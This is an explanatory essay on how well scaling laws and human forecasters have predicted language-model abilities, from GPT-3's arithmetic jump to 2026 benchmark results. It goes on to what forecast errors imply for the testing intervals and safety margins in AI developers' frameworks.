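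Christiano offered to predict revenue, benchmark scores or any other measure Yudkowsky named. Yudkowsky answered that he cared about milestones that are hard to define in advance. Someone could always find a smooth trend underlying them afterwards, but forecasting with it would require knowing which point on the trend corresponds to which milestone. Christiano's approach does well at predicting GPT-3's loss and average scores, but Yudkowsky's objection holds for the abilities that surprised people. Yudkowsky's own view did not predict those abilities either.

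### Method or luck?

Branwen argues that the rise of deep learning was easy to foresee for anyone who listened to the right people. He names five, including Sutskever, Amodei and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1998 Moravec used trends in the price of computing to predict that affordable machines would match the brains of lizards and mice in the 2010s and begin to rival humans in the 2020s. Branwen finds that this method has held up well. It estimates when hardware will be cheap enough, but it doesn't predict which tasks a text predictor will master at 175 billion parameters.

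A more basic problem is that Branwen drew up the list in 2020. If a thousand people flipped coins to answer ten yes-or-no questions such as "will larger models keep getting better?", about one would get all ten right and appear to have foresight. Commentators also borrow one another's arguments, so five believers in scale who turn out to be right are much weaker evidence than five independent forecasts.

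Branwen's case suggests that believing in scale was not enough to forecast GPT-3. At the end of 2019 he was among the most enthusiastic public supporters of scaling, yet GPT-3's continued gains surprised him. He says he knows of nobody who predicted quantitatively where the gains would appear, or who successfully predicted GPT-3's specific abilities on record. The LessWrong user avturchin came close to predicting its size, and Kaplan and McCandlish had a tested method for predicting loss, but neither forecast covered where the gains would appear or which abilities GPT-3 would have.

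To separate method from luck, we would need a record of forecasts with dates and numbers, including all the misses, on questions where the two sides disagreed. Both enthusiasts and many sceptics expected GPT-3 to have a lower loss than GPT-2, so being right about that is little evidence of skill. Suppose instead that in 2019 an enthusiast had given a 60% chance, and a sceptic 5%, that a model of 175 billion parameters would solve most two-digit sums from a prompt. GPT-3's success would then have favoured the enthusiast's view by 12 to 1. Forecasts on a few questions like that, covering different abilities, would have been better evidence than all the essays.

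Branwen came closer to such a record in May 2022, when he published a list of expectations for the next two years. He later added verdicts. He correctly expected AI to start generating music. He also expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and calls this his most important error. He judges a prediction about data in tables largely true and one about resistance to deliberately misleading images unproven. Most of the predictions have no probabilities, and Branwen graded them himself, but the list does include his misses.

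nostalgebraist's essay of 2021 also made predictions that could fail. It said that larger language models would be useful but "banal", and that they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. The prediction about reasoning has turned out badly, although developers have since added training methods that go beyond predicting text. Few others took such a risk. In December 2020, with GPT-3's results in front of them, almost no researchers would say publicly which abilities a model of a trillion parameters would have.

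## Have the same methods predicted later models?

The same methods have predicted some properties of later models well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Researchers can also forecast average scores across many tasks to within about six points when extrapolating to only ten times as much compute. Single abilities have been much harder to predict, especially when current models score close to zero on them. People who forecast by judgement have usually underestimated progress.

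### Why registered forecasts are stronger evidence

Anyone who extrapolates from GPT-2's scores to GPT-3's size today already knows GPT-3's scores, and can choose a method that comes close to them. If ten independent methods each had a one in five chance of coming close by luck, someone who tried them all would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one that seemed to work.

A registered forecast takes away this freedom. Before the result exists, the forecaster writes down the test, the date and a predicted number, ideally with probabilities for other outcomes. The forecaster then can't quietly drop the forecast if it turns out to be wrong.

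Many studies use back-tests instead. A researcher hides the scores of the largest models, fits a curve to the rest and compares it with the hidden scores. Repeating this for hundreds of tasks gives an error rate, which a hindcast of a single model can't provide. But the researcher usually chooses the type of curve already knowing roughly how the field turned out.

### Extending GPT-3's scores

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used the few-shot scores of the eight GPT-3 models to project the scores of larger models. Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into eleven equally weighted categories and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the highest score that seemed possible, about five points above human performance where a human score existed. In OpenAI's own average, arithmetic had the most weight because it had ten tests, so the sudden rise in arithmetic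 scores made overall progress seem to speed up.

Finnveden plotted these scores against loss, whereas Brown and colleagues had plotted theirs against the number of parameters. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, which was more than was efficient for the small ones. The extra text made the small models unusually good for their size, so a curve against size would have understated the gains from larger models. Plotting against loss avoids this problem if two models with the same loss do about equally well on benchmarks. Finnveden then used a formula from Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute it would take to reach each lower loss.

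According to the curves, near-maximum scores would require at least a thousandfold increase in compute. Finnveden would have been "somewhat surprised" if a hundredfold increase had been enough.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that it used about 64 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI reported its scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks behind Finnveden's curves:

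| Benchmark, few-shot | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science) | 51.5% | 96.3% | above |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next step) | 79.3% | 95.3% | on it |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 77.7% | 87.5% | below |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), F1 | 36.5 | 80.9 | below |

GPT-4's average was on Finnveden's 2023 curve. Unlike the 2020 version, this curve included the scores of Google's PaLM and used DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, which gives a lower loss for the same compute than the formula from Kaplan and colleagues. GPT-4 came close to the maximum on two of the four tests sooner than the 2020 curve predicted. The link between loss and scores seems to have held up better than the link between compute and loss, which changed when laboratories learned to balance model size and data.

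PaLM-2 was also near the average trend, as PaLM had been a year earlier. But Google had not published PaLM-2's size, and leaked figures leave its effective compute uncertain by a factor of more than three. PaLM-2 is slightly above the trend at the low end of that range and slightly below it at the high end.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the approach on 36 models of 11 designs, trained with amounts of compute that spanned five orders of magnitude. It estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted S-curves to the scores and back-tested them. When extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, the curves missed overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench by six points on average. That is accurate enough to be useful, since the MMLU score rose by more than 40 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4, with less than a hundredfold increase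 in compute.

Individual tasks were less predictable. The error was under 10% for more than half of them but far larger for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. Epoch AI also found that a curve fitted only to low-scoring models could not predict far ahead.

### Forecasts from small training runs

A laboratory can train small models in the same way as the large one it is planning, which gives it an advantage over outsiders. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's loss from a power law with a floor:

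loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is training compute, b is negative and c is the floor. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began. GPT-4's final loss closely matched the prediction. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data, so memorized text could not distort the result. By comparison, the scaling law of January 2020 had to be extrapolated only about a hundredfold in compute to reach GPT-3.

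OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The formula was again a power law:

−(average logarithm of the pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a similar formula in two steps, from scale to loss and from loss to score. The probability that a model writes a correct answer is the product of the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens, and each of these is e raised to minus the loss on that token. If the loss on every token shrinks toward zero as the same power of the model's size N, then:

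pass rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and every tenfold increase in size halves the quantity c × N^(−α). The pass rate then rises from 1% to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. If the smallest model made only one attempt at each of a few problems, it would probably score zero. A researcher who runs it hundreds of times can measure the 1% pass rate and use it in a forecast.

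The method works only for problems that small models can already solve occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. Before GPT-4's training ended, it registered predictions based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four of the others were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI published the forecasts together with the results. It graphed only one group, so outsiders can't calculate the errors for the others.

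This formula would not have predicted how well GPT-3 does arithmetic. When extended from the three-digit addition scores of the models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, it gives 4% for GPT-3, which scored 80%. The pass rates were measurable, but the improvement did not follow the power law.

Extrapolation also failed on Hindsight Neglect, a task that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes as asking whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a bet offers a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $10, and the person who takes it loses. The bet was still a good one, because it was worth $89 on average. In the prompt's solved examples, however, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model can wrongly learn to judge a bet by its outcome. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so a forecaster who extended the earlier scores would have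 predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Outsiders have made two-step forecasts too. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* reviews one that a blogger published in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out. The blogger estimated GPT-4's compute, used scaling laws to predict a loss of 1.87 nats per word, and then predicted an MMLU score of 79.4% from that loss by fitting a straight line to earlier models' results. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The blogger's compute estimate was about a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure.

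The blogger considered the forecast fairly accurate because it was only 8% below the true score. A commenter objected that it predicted about 50% too many errors, since it implied 20.6% wrong answers and GPT-4 gave 13.6%. The blogger estimated from GPT-4's score that its loss was about 1.85 nats. By that estimate, an error of about 1% in the loss corresponded to an error of seven points on MMLU. A very accurate forecast of loss can therefore still leave a benchmark score quite uncertain.

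### Forecasts across many laboratories' models

Outsiders can't train a series of large models, but they can compare the many models that others have released. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 open models on eight standard benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores. They then fitted S-curves linking these three numbers to scores on harder tests. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with at most about a quarter of GPT-3's compute and checked them on the other 30, which were trained with more.

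The harder tests included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had described as emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. The curves predicted where scores would rise, often using results from models that scored only slightly above chance. Curves based on compute did much worse, because some model families perform better than others with the same compute. In May 2024 the researchers registered their formulas for future models. That September they tested the formulas on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up.

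This is strong evidence that abilities are related to one another, but the formulas need a model's scores on standard benchmarks, so forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet means predicting those scores first. Old thresholds also go out of date quickly. So many of the 47 smaller models were already nearly perfect at the arithmetic tests that the researchers had to lower the compute limit to about a fifteenth of GPT-3's compute to make the prediction difficult.

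*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict. Suppose a model's probability for the right option rises from 20% to 30%. It now answers correctly if each of the three wrong options has less than 30%, but not if one has 35%. A forecaster therefore has to predict both the probability of the right option and how the rest is divided among the wrong ones.

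Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, cite this work and a 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues as evidence that benchmark scores can be noisy and only loosely tied to loss. Their own method predicts the best score developers are likely to reach with a given amount of compute. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98% of models at each level of compute should not exceed. They fitted these estimates to models from one period and tested them on models from the next, which usually lasted three months.

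On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models within the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult maths problems, newer models exceeded the boundary more often than expected. These results measure the share of models within the boundary, so they give little indication of how many points the boundary itself is off. Using the same limit for every model, regardless of compute, gave an average error of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve, so knowing the compute helped only modestly. The main test left out newer models whose compute was outside the earlier range, so it did not test extrapolation to larger models.

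### How human forecasters have done

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on several benchmarks for June 2022. Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected 57% on MMLU, and the actual best score was 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school maths contests, they expected about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual best score was 50%. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters had.

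The miss on MATH depended heavily on the date. The paper that reported 50% came out one day before the deadline, and the previous published record was about 7%. If the paper had appeared two days later, the forecast of 13% would have been too high. A smooth curve fits such progress poorly because a single paper can produce several years' worth of expected improvement.

Forecasts for the following year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered probability distributions for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to that score or lower. The best MMLU score, 86.4%, was at the 66th percentile. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters again underestimated the MMLU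 score. Their median was about 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods would probably give 74%.

Experts asked about broader abilities made worse predictions. According to Planned Obsolescence, machine-learning researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so within months.

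The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared subject experts with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events of many kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to the progress that happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
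|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, including ones on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule either.

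In a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions with clear answers by June 2023. The compute questions partly concerned supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, so they provide little evidence about training runs. About 70% of the forecasts beat a weak baseline that spread probability evenly over the possible answers.

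A later survey asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to predict scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
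| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The average error on the four percentage scores was about ten points, which is good for a year of such rapid change. The forecasters also had help, because OpenAI announced a model called o3 while the survey was open. It scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified. Most respondents expected fast progress in general, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

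The forecasters did worse on questions about effects outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had not expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

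### Results from 2026

AI progress in 2026 was faster than most forecasters predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews forecasts that he and others made for a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In August 2025 Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Respondents to the earlier survey had predicted 40% by the end of 2025, so they were more accurate than the later forecasters, who had more information.

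On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was also well above the panel's average, but models reached 53% a year before that date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030.

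The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas.

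Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon automates its own development, included many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's writers, estimated in February 2026 that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

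Their grading also shows why a registered forecast has to be precise. One prediction was about the length of programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The same results look either on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on which curve counts as the forecast.

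### When forecasts succeed

Forecasts have worked best for averages over many tasks, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. GPT-4 scored above the trend on school science and below it on pronouns and reading, but its average was on trend.

Short extrapolations also help. In Epoch AI's back-tests, the error grew steadily as predictions reached further ahead. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated much further, but loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and OpenAI trained the small models the same way as GPT-4.

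Forecasts based on compute depend on the training method staying the same, because compute doesn't capture other improvements. Steinhardt estimated that about 11 points of the 18-point gain on MATH between 2022 and 2023 came from a larger model, more data and a better balance between the two. By his estimate, another 8 came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, while less maths-specific training lowered the score by about a point. A forecast based on scale alone would have missed nearly half of the gain.

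Zhang, Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern across thousands of models. On a test that mainly requires knowledge, models trained only to predict the next token scored close to the best results that further training had achieved with the same compute. They scored far below the best results on difficult maths and on following detailed instructions. An old curve is therefore more likely to remain accurate for knowledge than for maths, where developers keep finding better ways to train models.

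Todd made a related mistake in early 2025. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Just after a trend changes, forecasters can't use extrapolation to decide which trend to extend.

Forecasts also need a starting score well above zero. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, didn't provide one. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

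If the best score in March was 0.5%, the odds of success were 1 to 199. Eight months later, the score would be 7% if those odds doubled every two months, or 56% if they doubled every month. The true result was higher still. A score under 1% reflects too few successes to show which rate is right. Todd admits overlooking how such curves behave. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial on an ordinary chart, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

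GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A forecast of 95% made in March would have been 25 points too high on the standard setup and 5 points too low on the adapted one. A forecaster therefore has to specify the setup as well as the test, just as a forecaster of GPT-3's scores would have had to specify the prompts.

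## How large a safety margin do the misses call for?

GPT-3's arithmetic results support a margin of about twentyfold in compute between the model that sets off a warning and the model that would be dangerous. This assumes that the developer tests at every fourfold increase in compute, and that people later improve a finished model by the equivalent of another fivefold increase. With that margin, the warning has to go off when a model gets only about 2% of three-digit sums right, compared with GPT-3's 80%. The margin works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test. The leading developers set fixed testing intervals in 2023 and 2024, but have since replaced them with looser rules.

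### Compute, time and ability

A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between a model it has tested and a level it judges dangerous. If a model would become dangerous after 1,000 petaflop/s-days of training and the developer adds safeguards at 100, the margin in compute is a factor of ten. The margin in time is the number of months between the warning and the danger. The margin in measured ability is the gap between two test scores, such as 30% for the warning and 80% for the danger.

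Converting a margin in compute into a margin in time requires knowing how fast compute is growing. The compute used to train OpenAI's largest language model grew roughly a hundredfold in the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, or fourfold every four and a half months. At that pace, a twentyfold margin is used up in about ten months.

The size of the margin should depend on how wrong forecasts tend to be. Suppose a forecaster predicts the compute needed for an ability to appear, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the margin that keeps the risk of reaching the dangerous level without a warning to 1 in 20 or 1 in 100.

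| Two-thirds of forecasts land within a factor of | Margin for a 1 in 20 risk | Margin for a 1 in 100 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3-fold | 5-fold |
| 3 | 6-fold | 13-fold |
| 10 | 44-fold | about 210-fold |

The forecast of GPT-3's three-digit addition was worse than any in the table. The logistic curve fitted to the four smallest models' scores reaches 50% only at about a hundred trillion parameters. The models actually reached 50% somewhere between 13 billion and 175 billion, so the curve missed by a factor of at least several hundred. A margin that allowed for such a miss would have put the warning below GPT-2's level of compute.

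A margin that large would be unworkable. The alternative is to test often, so that each forecast needs to extend only to the next test.

### Checkpoints on the way to GPT-3

All eight GPT-3 models trained on the same number of tokens, so their training compute rises in proportion to their size. The 175-billion-parameter model was about 13 times as large as the 13-billion-parameter model and used about 13 times the compute, and its score on three-digit addition was 80%, up from 8%. Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities may similarly appear in large models with no sign of them in smaller ones, which makes it hard to give assurances about safety.

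Testing at every fourfold increase in size would have put one checkpoint inside that gap, at 52 billion parameters. If the odds of a right answer rose at a steady rate between the two sizes, that model would have solved about 40% of the sums, splitting the 72-point jump into jumps of about 33 and 39 points.

A developer starting from GPT-2 would have had three checkpoints before GPT-3. Their positions depend on how much compute GPT-2 used, which outsiders know only roughly. The table shows the results if GPT-2 used 20 or 50 petaflop/s-days, again assuming the odds rise steadily between the sizes OpenAI trained.

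| | Compute, if GPT-2 used 20 | Three-digit sums right | Compute, if GPT-2 used 50 | Three-digit sums right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 80 | under 1% | 200 | about 3% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 320 | about 10% | 800 | about 30% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 1,280 | about 47% | 3,200 | about 77% |
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 80% | 3,640 | 80% |

With either starting point, the checkpoints would have shown that addition was improving quickly and had not levelled off, but not where the improvement would stop. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model recovered 28% of words whose letters had been rotated and solved 8% of three-digit additions. The full GPT-3 recovered 38% of the words and solved 80% of the additions. A developer who worried most about the task with the higher score at 13 billion parameters would therefore have focused on the one that improved far less.

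Testing the checkpoints would also have missed any ability that was not on the test list, and in 2019 few people would have included arithmetic. To show how easily a harmful use can go unnoticed, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this, and the researchers think nobody should use a language model for it, but the models would make such predictions if prompted.

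A checkpoint should be a separate, fully trained model, because testing GPT-3 partway through its training schedule would have understated what that much compute could achieve. If each model uses a quarter of the compute of the next larger one, training all the smaller models adds at most a third to the cost of the largest (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). For GPT-3, that would have been about $1.5 million on top of the estimated $4.6 million.

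### Abilities that people found later

A test score also depends on how well the tester prompts the model. In 2022 Jason Wei and others at Google reported that models scored much higher on problems with several steps when the examples in the prompt showed the working as well as the answer. The largest PaLM model solved 18% of a set of grade-school word problems when the examples showed only the answers, and 57% when it was given eight examples with the working written out.

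In May 2022, two years after GPT-3's publication, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that a model didn't need the examples. When they added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions improved from 18% to 79% on a set of arithmetic word problems called MultiArith, and from 10% to 41% on the grade-school problems.

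The original GPT-3's score on MultiArith also rose, from 3% to 20% with the added sentence and to 44% with worked solutions. Neither method required new training, so OpenAI could have measured the gains before release if anyone there had thought of it. Tests on smaller models would not have revealed them, because the versions of GPT-3 with up to 6.7 billion parameters scored about 5% or less with every kind of prompt.

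In 2023, Tom Davidson and three co-authors estimated how much more training compute would have raised a model's score by the same amount as each such improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed, which included better prompting, fine-tuning and giving the model tools, were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The techniques usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

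Some gains look even larger. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This measures how helpful people found the answers, and the smaller model had not acquired GPT-3's knowledge or its skill at arithmetic. But even a fivefold gain is larger than the step between two checkpoints in a fourfold schedule, and a developer can't test improvements that don't exist yet.

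### Where the warning would have to go off

The warning has to come early enough to cover the growth in compute before the next test, any later improvements to the model, and the error in estimating where the danger begins. All three are factors, so they multiply:

margin = growth between tests × value of later improvements × allowance for error

If tests are run at every fourfold increase, later improvements are worth fivefold and no allowance is made for error, the margin is 4 × 5 × 1 = 20. If the estimate of the dangerous level could be twice the true level, the margin doubles to 40.

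Suppose it were dangerous for a model to solve 80% of three-digit sums, which would put GPT-3 exactly at the limit. The table shows which model would have had to set off the warning.

| Margin in compute | Size of the warning model | Three-digit sums right |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 44 billion | about 35% |
| 6-fold | 29 billion | about 23% |
| 20-fold | 9 billion | about 2% |
| 40-fold | 4 billion | under 1% |

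A 2% warning threshold is hard to use. On a 100-question test, a model with a true score of 2% has a 13% chance of getting nothing right, so the developer would need many more questions or a finer-grained score. The warning would also go off for tasks on which models never reach the score that counts as dangerous. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million parameters, solved about 2% of the easier anagrams and 5% of the rotated words, but the largest never scored above 40% on either.

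These figures come from one steep curve, and OpenAI trained only one model at each size. If performance on a task improved more gradually, a warning could come later and still leave the same margin in compute. But a developer learns how steep the curve is only after the score has started to rise.

### Fake news in 2019 and 2020

Researchers tested both GPT-2 and GPT-3 on an ability that could obviously be misused, writing convincing news articles. In August 2019 OpenAI reported a study in which Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, then at Cornell University, showed people news articles written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would.

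In November 2019 OpenAI published the Cornell team's average credibility ratings, out of 10, for three sizes of GPT-2:

| Parameters | 355 million | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 6.07 | 6.72 | 6.91 |

A forecaster could have extrapolated these ratings to GPT-3's size. Continuing the gain between the two larger models gives a rating of 8.2, and continuing the average gain across all three gives 9.6. Either rating would have been a reason to expect more convincing articles.

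Brown and colleagues showed people short news articles and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Readers were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model, 76% for the smallest GPT-3 model, 62% for the one with 1.3 billion parameters, 55% for the one with 13 billion and 52% for the full GPT-3.

The 2019 ratings were enough to forecast the direction of this result but not its size. No formula converts a credibility rating into a detection rate, since a reader can suspect that a machine wrote an article and still believe it. Running the detection test on small models first would have given a good forecast. A straight line through the results for the four smallest GPT-3 models falls to 50%, the rate for guessing, at about 15 billion parameters. That correctly implies that readers would do no better than guessing on articles from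 the largest model.

Fake news called for a different kind of safety margin from arithmetic. Models improved at writing it gradually enough to forecast, but by the time anyone measured this, GPT-2 was only 11 points behind a real newspaper. Human selection also hid part of the improvement. A propagandist with GPT-2 could already get a convincing article by generating several and discarding the bad ones. A model whose ordinary output is convincing saves that work, but a test of selected samples hardly shows the difference.

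### From fixed intervals to judgement

When AI companies began writing safety frameworks in 2023, they set testing intervals in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

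Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, planned in its first policy to test models after every fourfold increase in compute or every three months. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that version also set a sixfold buffer and required the company to spend 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities during tests. Because compute could grow fourfold between tests, the buffer left a factor of only 1.5 for everything else, including better prompting.

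In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time for thorough tests and better methods. It also replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how much a model's scores would improve with further scaling and research. It explained that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require.

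The other two companies also dropped their numbers. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for an alert level that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous, but doesn't specify how far below the dangerous level it should be. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties its tests mainly to planned releases and significant changes in a model.

| Developer | First testing interval | Checkpoints in a hundredfold increase | Later rule |
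|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2-fold | 6 | tests before releases and after significant changes (2025) |
| Anthropic | 4-fold, or three months | 3 | a report on risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 6-fold, or three months of fine-tuning | 2 | an alert level below the dangerous one (2025) |

If a schedule is set in months, more progress happens in each interval when progress speeds up. Anthropic's policy gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold a year, or 81-fold at twice that rate of progress. Six months would then bring threefold growth at the normal rate and ninefold growth at the doubled rate, and ninefold is more than the old sixfold buffer. Such a speedup may no longer be hypothetical. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic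 says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

The policy partly allows for this. If Anthropic concludes that a model it has deployed internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But that rule applies only after the company has recognized the increase in risk, so it can't serve as a warning.

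The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, requires a safety margin but doesn't set its size. Companies that sign it choose their own trigger points for tests, which they may define in compute. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for abilities that improve after the test, for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. A record of old forecasts is directly relevant to the last of these. But the rules are for much larger models than GPT-3. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 32 times GPT-3's total.

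### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, who was at OpenAI when it built GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, has proposed a safety margin measured in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed principles for a law, covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models.

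The speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Another rule in the plan, as Parekh (2026) describes it in *AI*, would block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, though it may extend this. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

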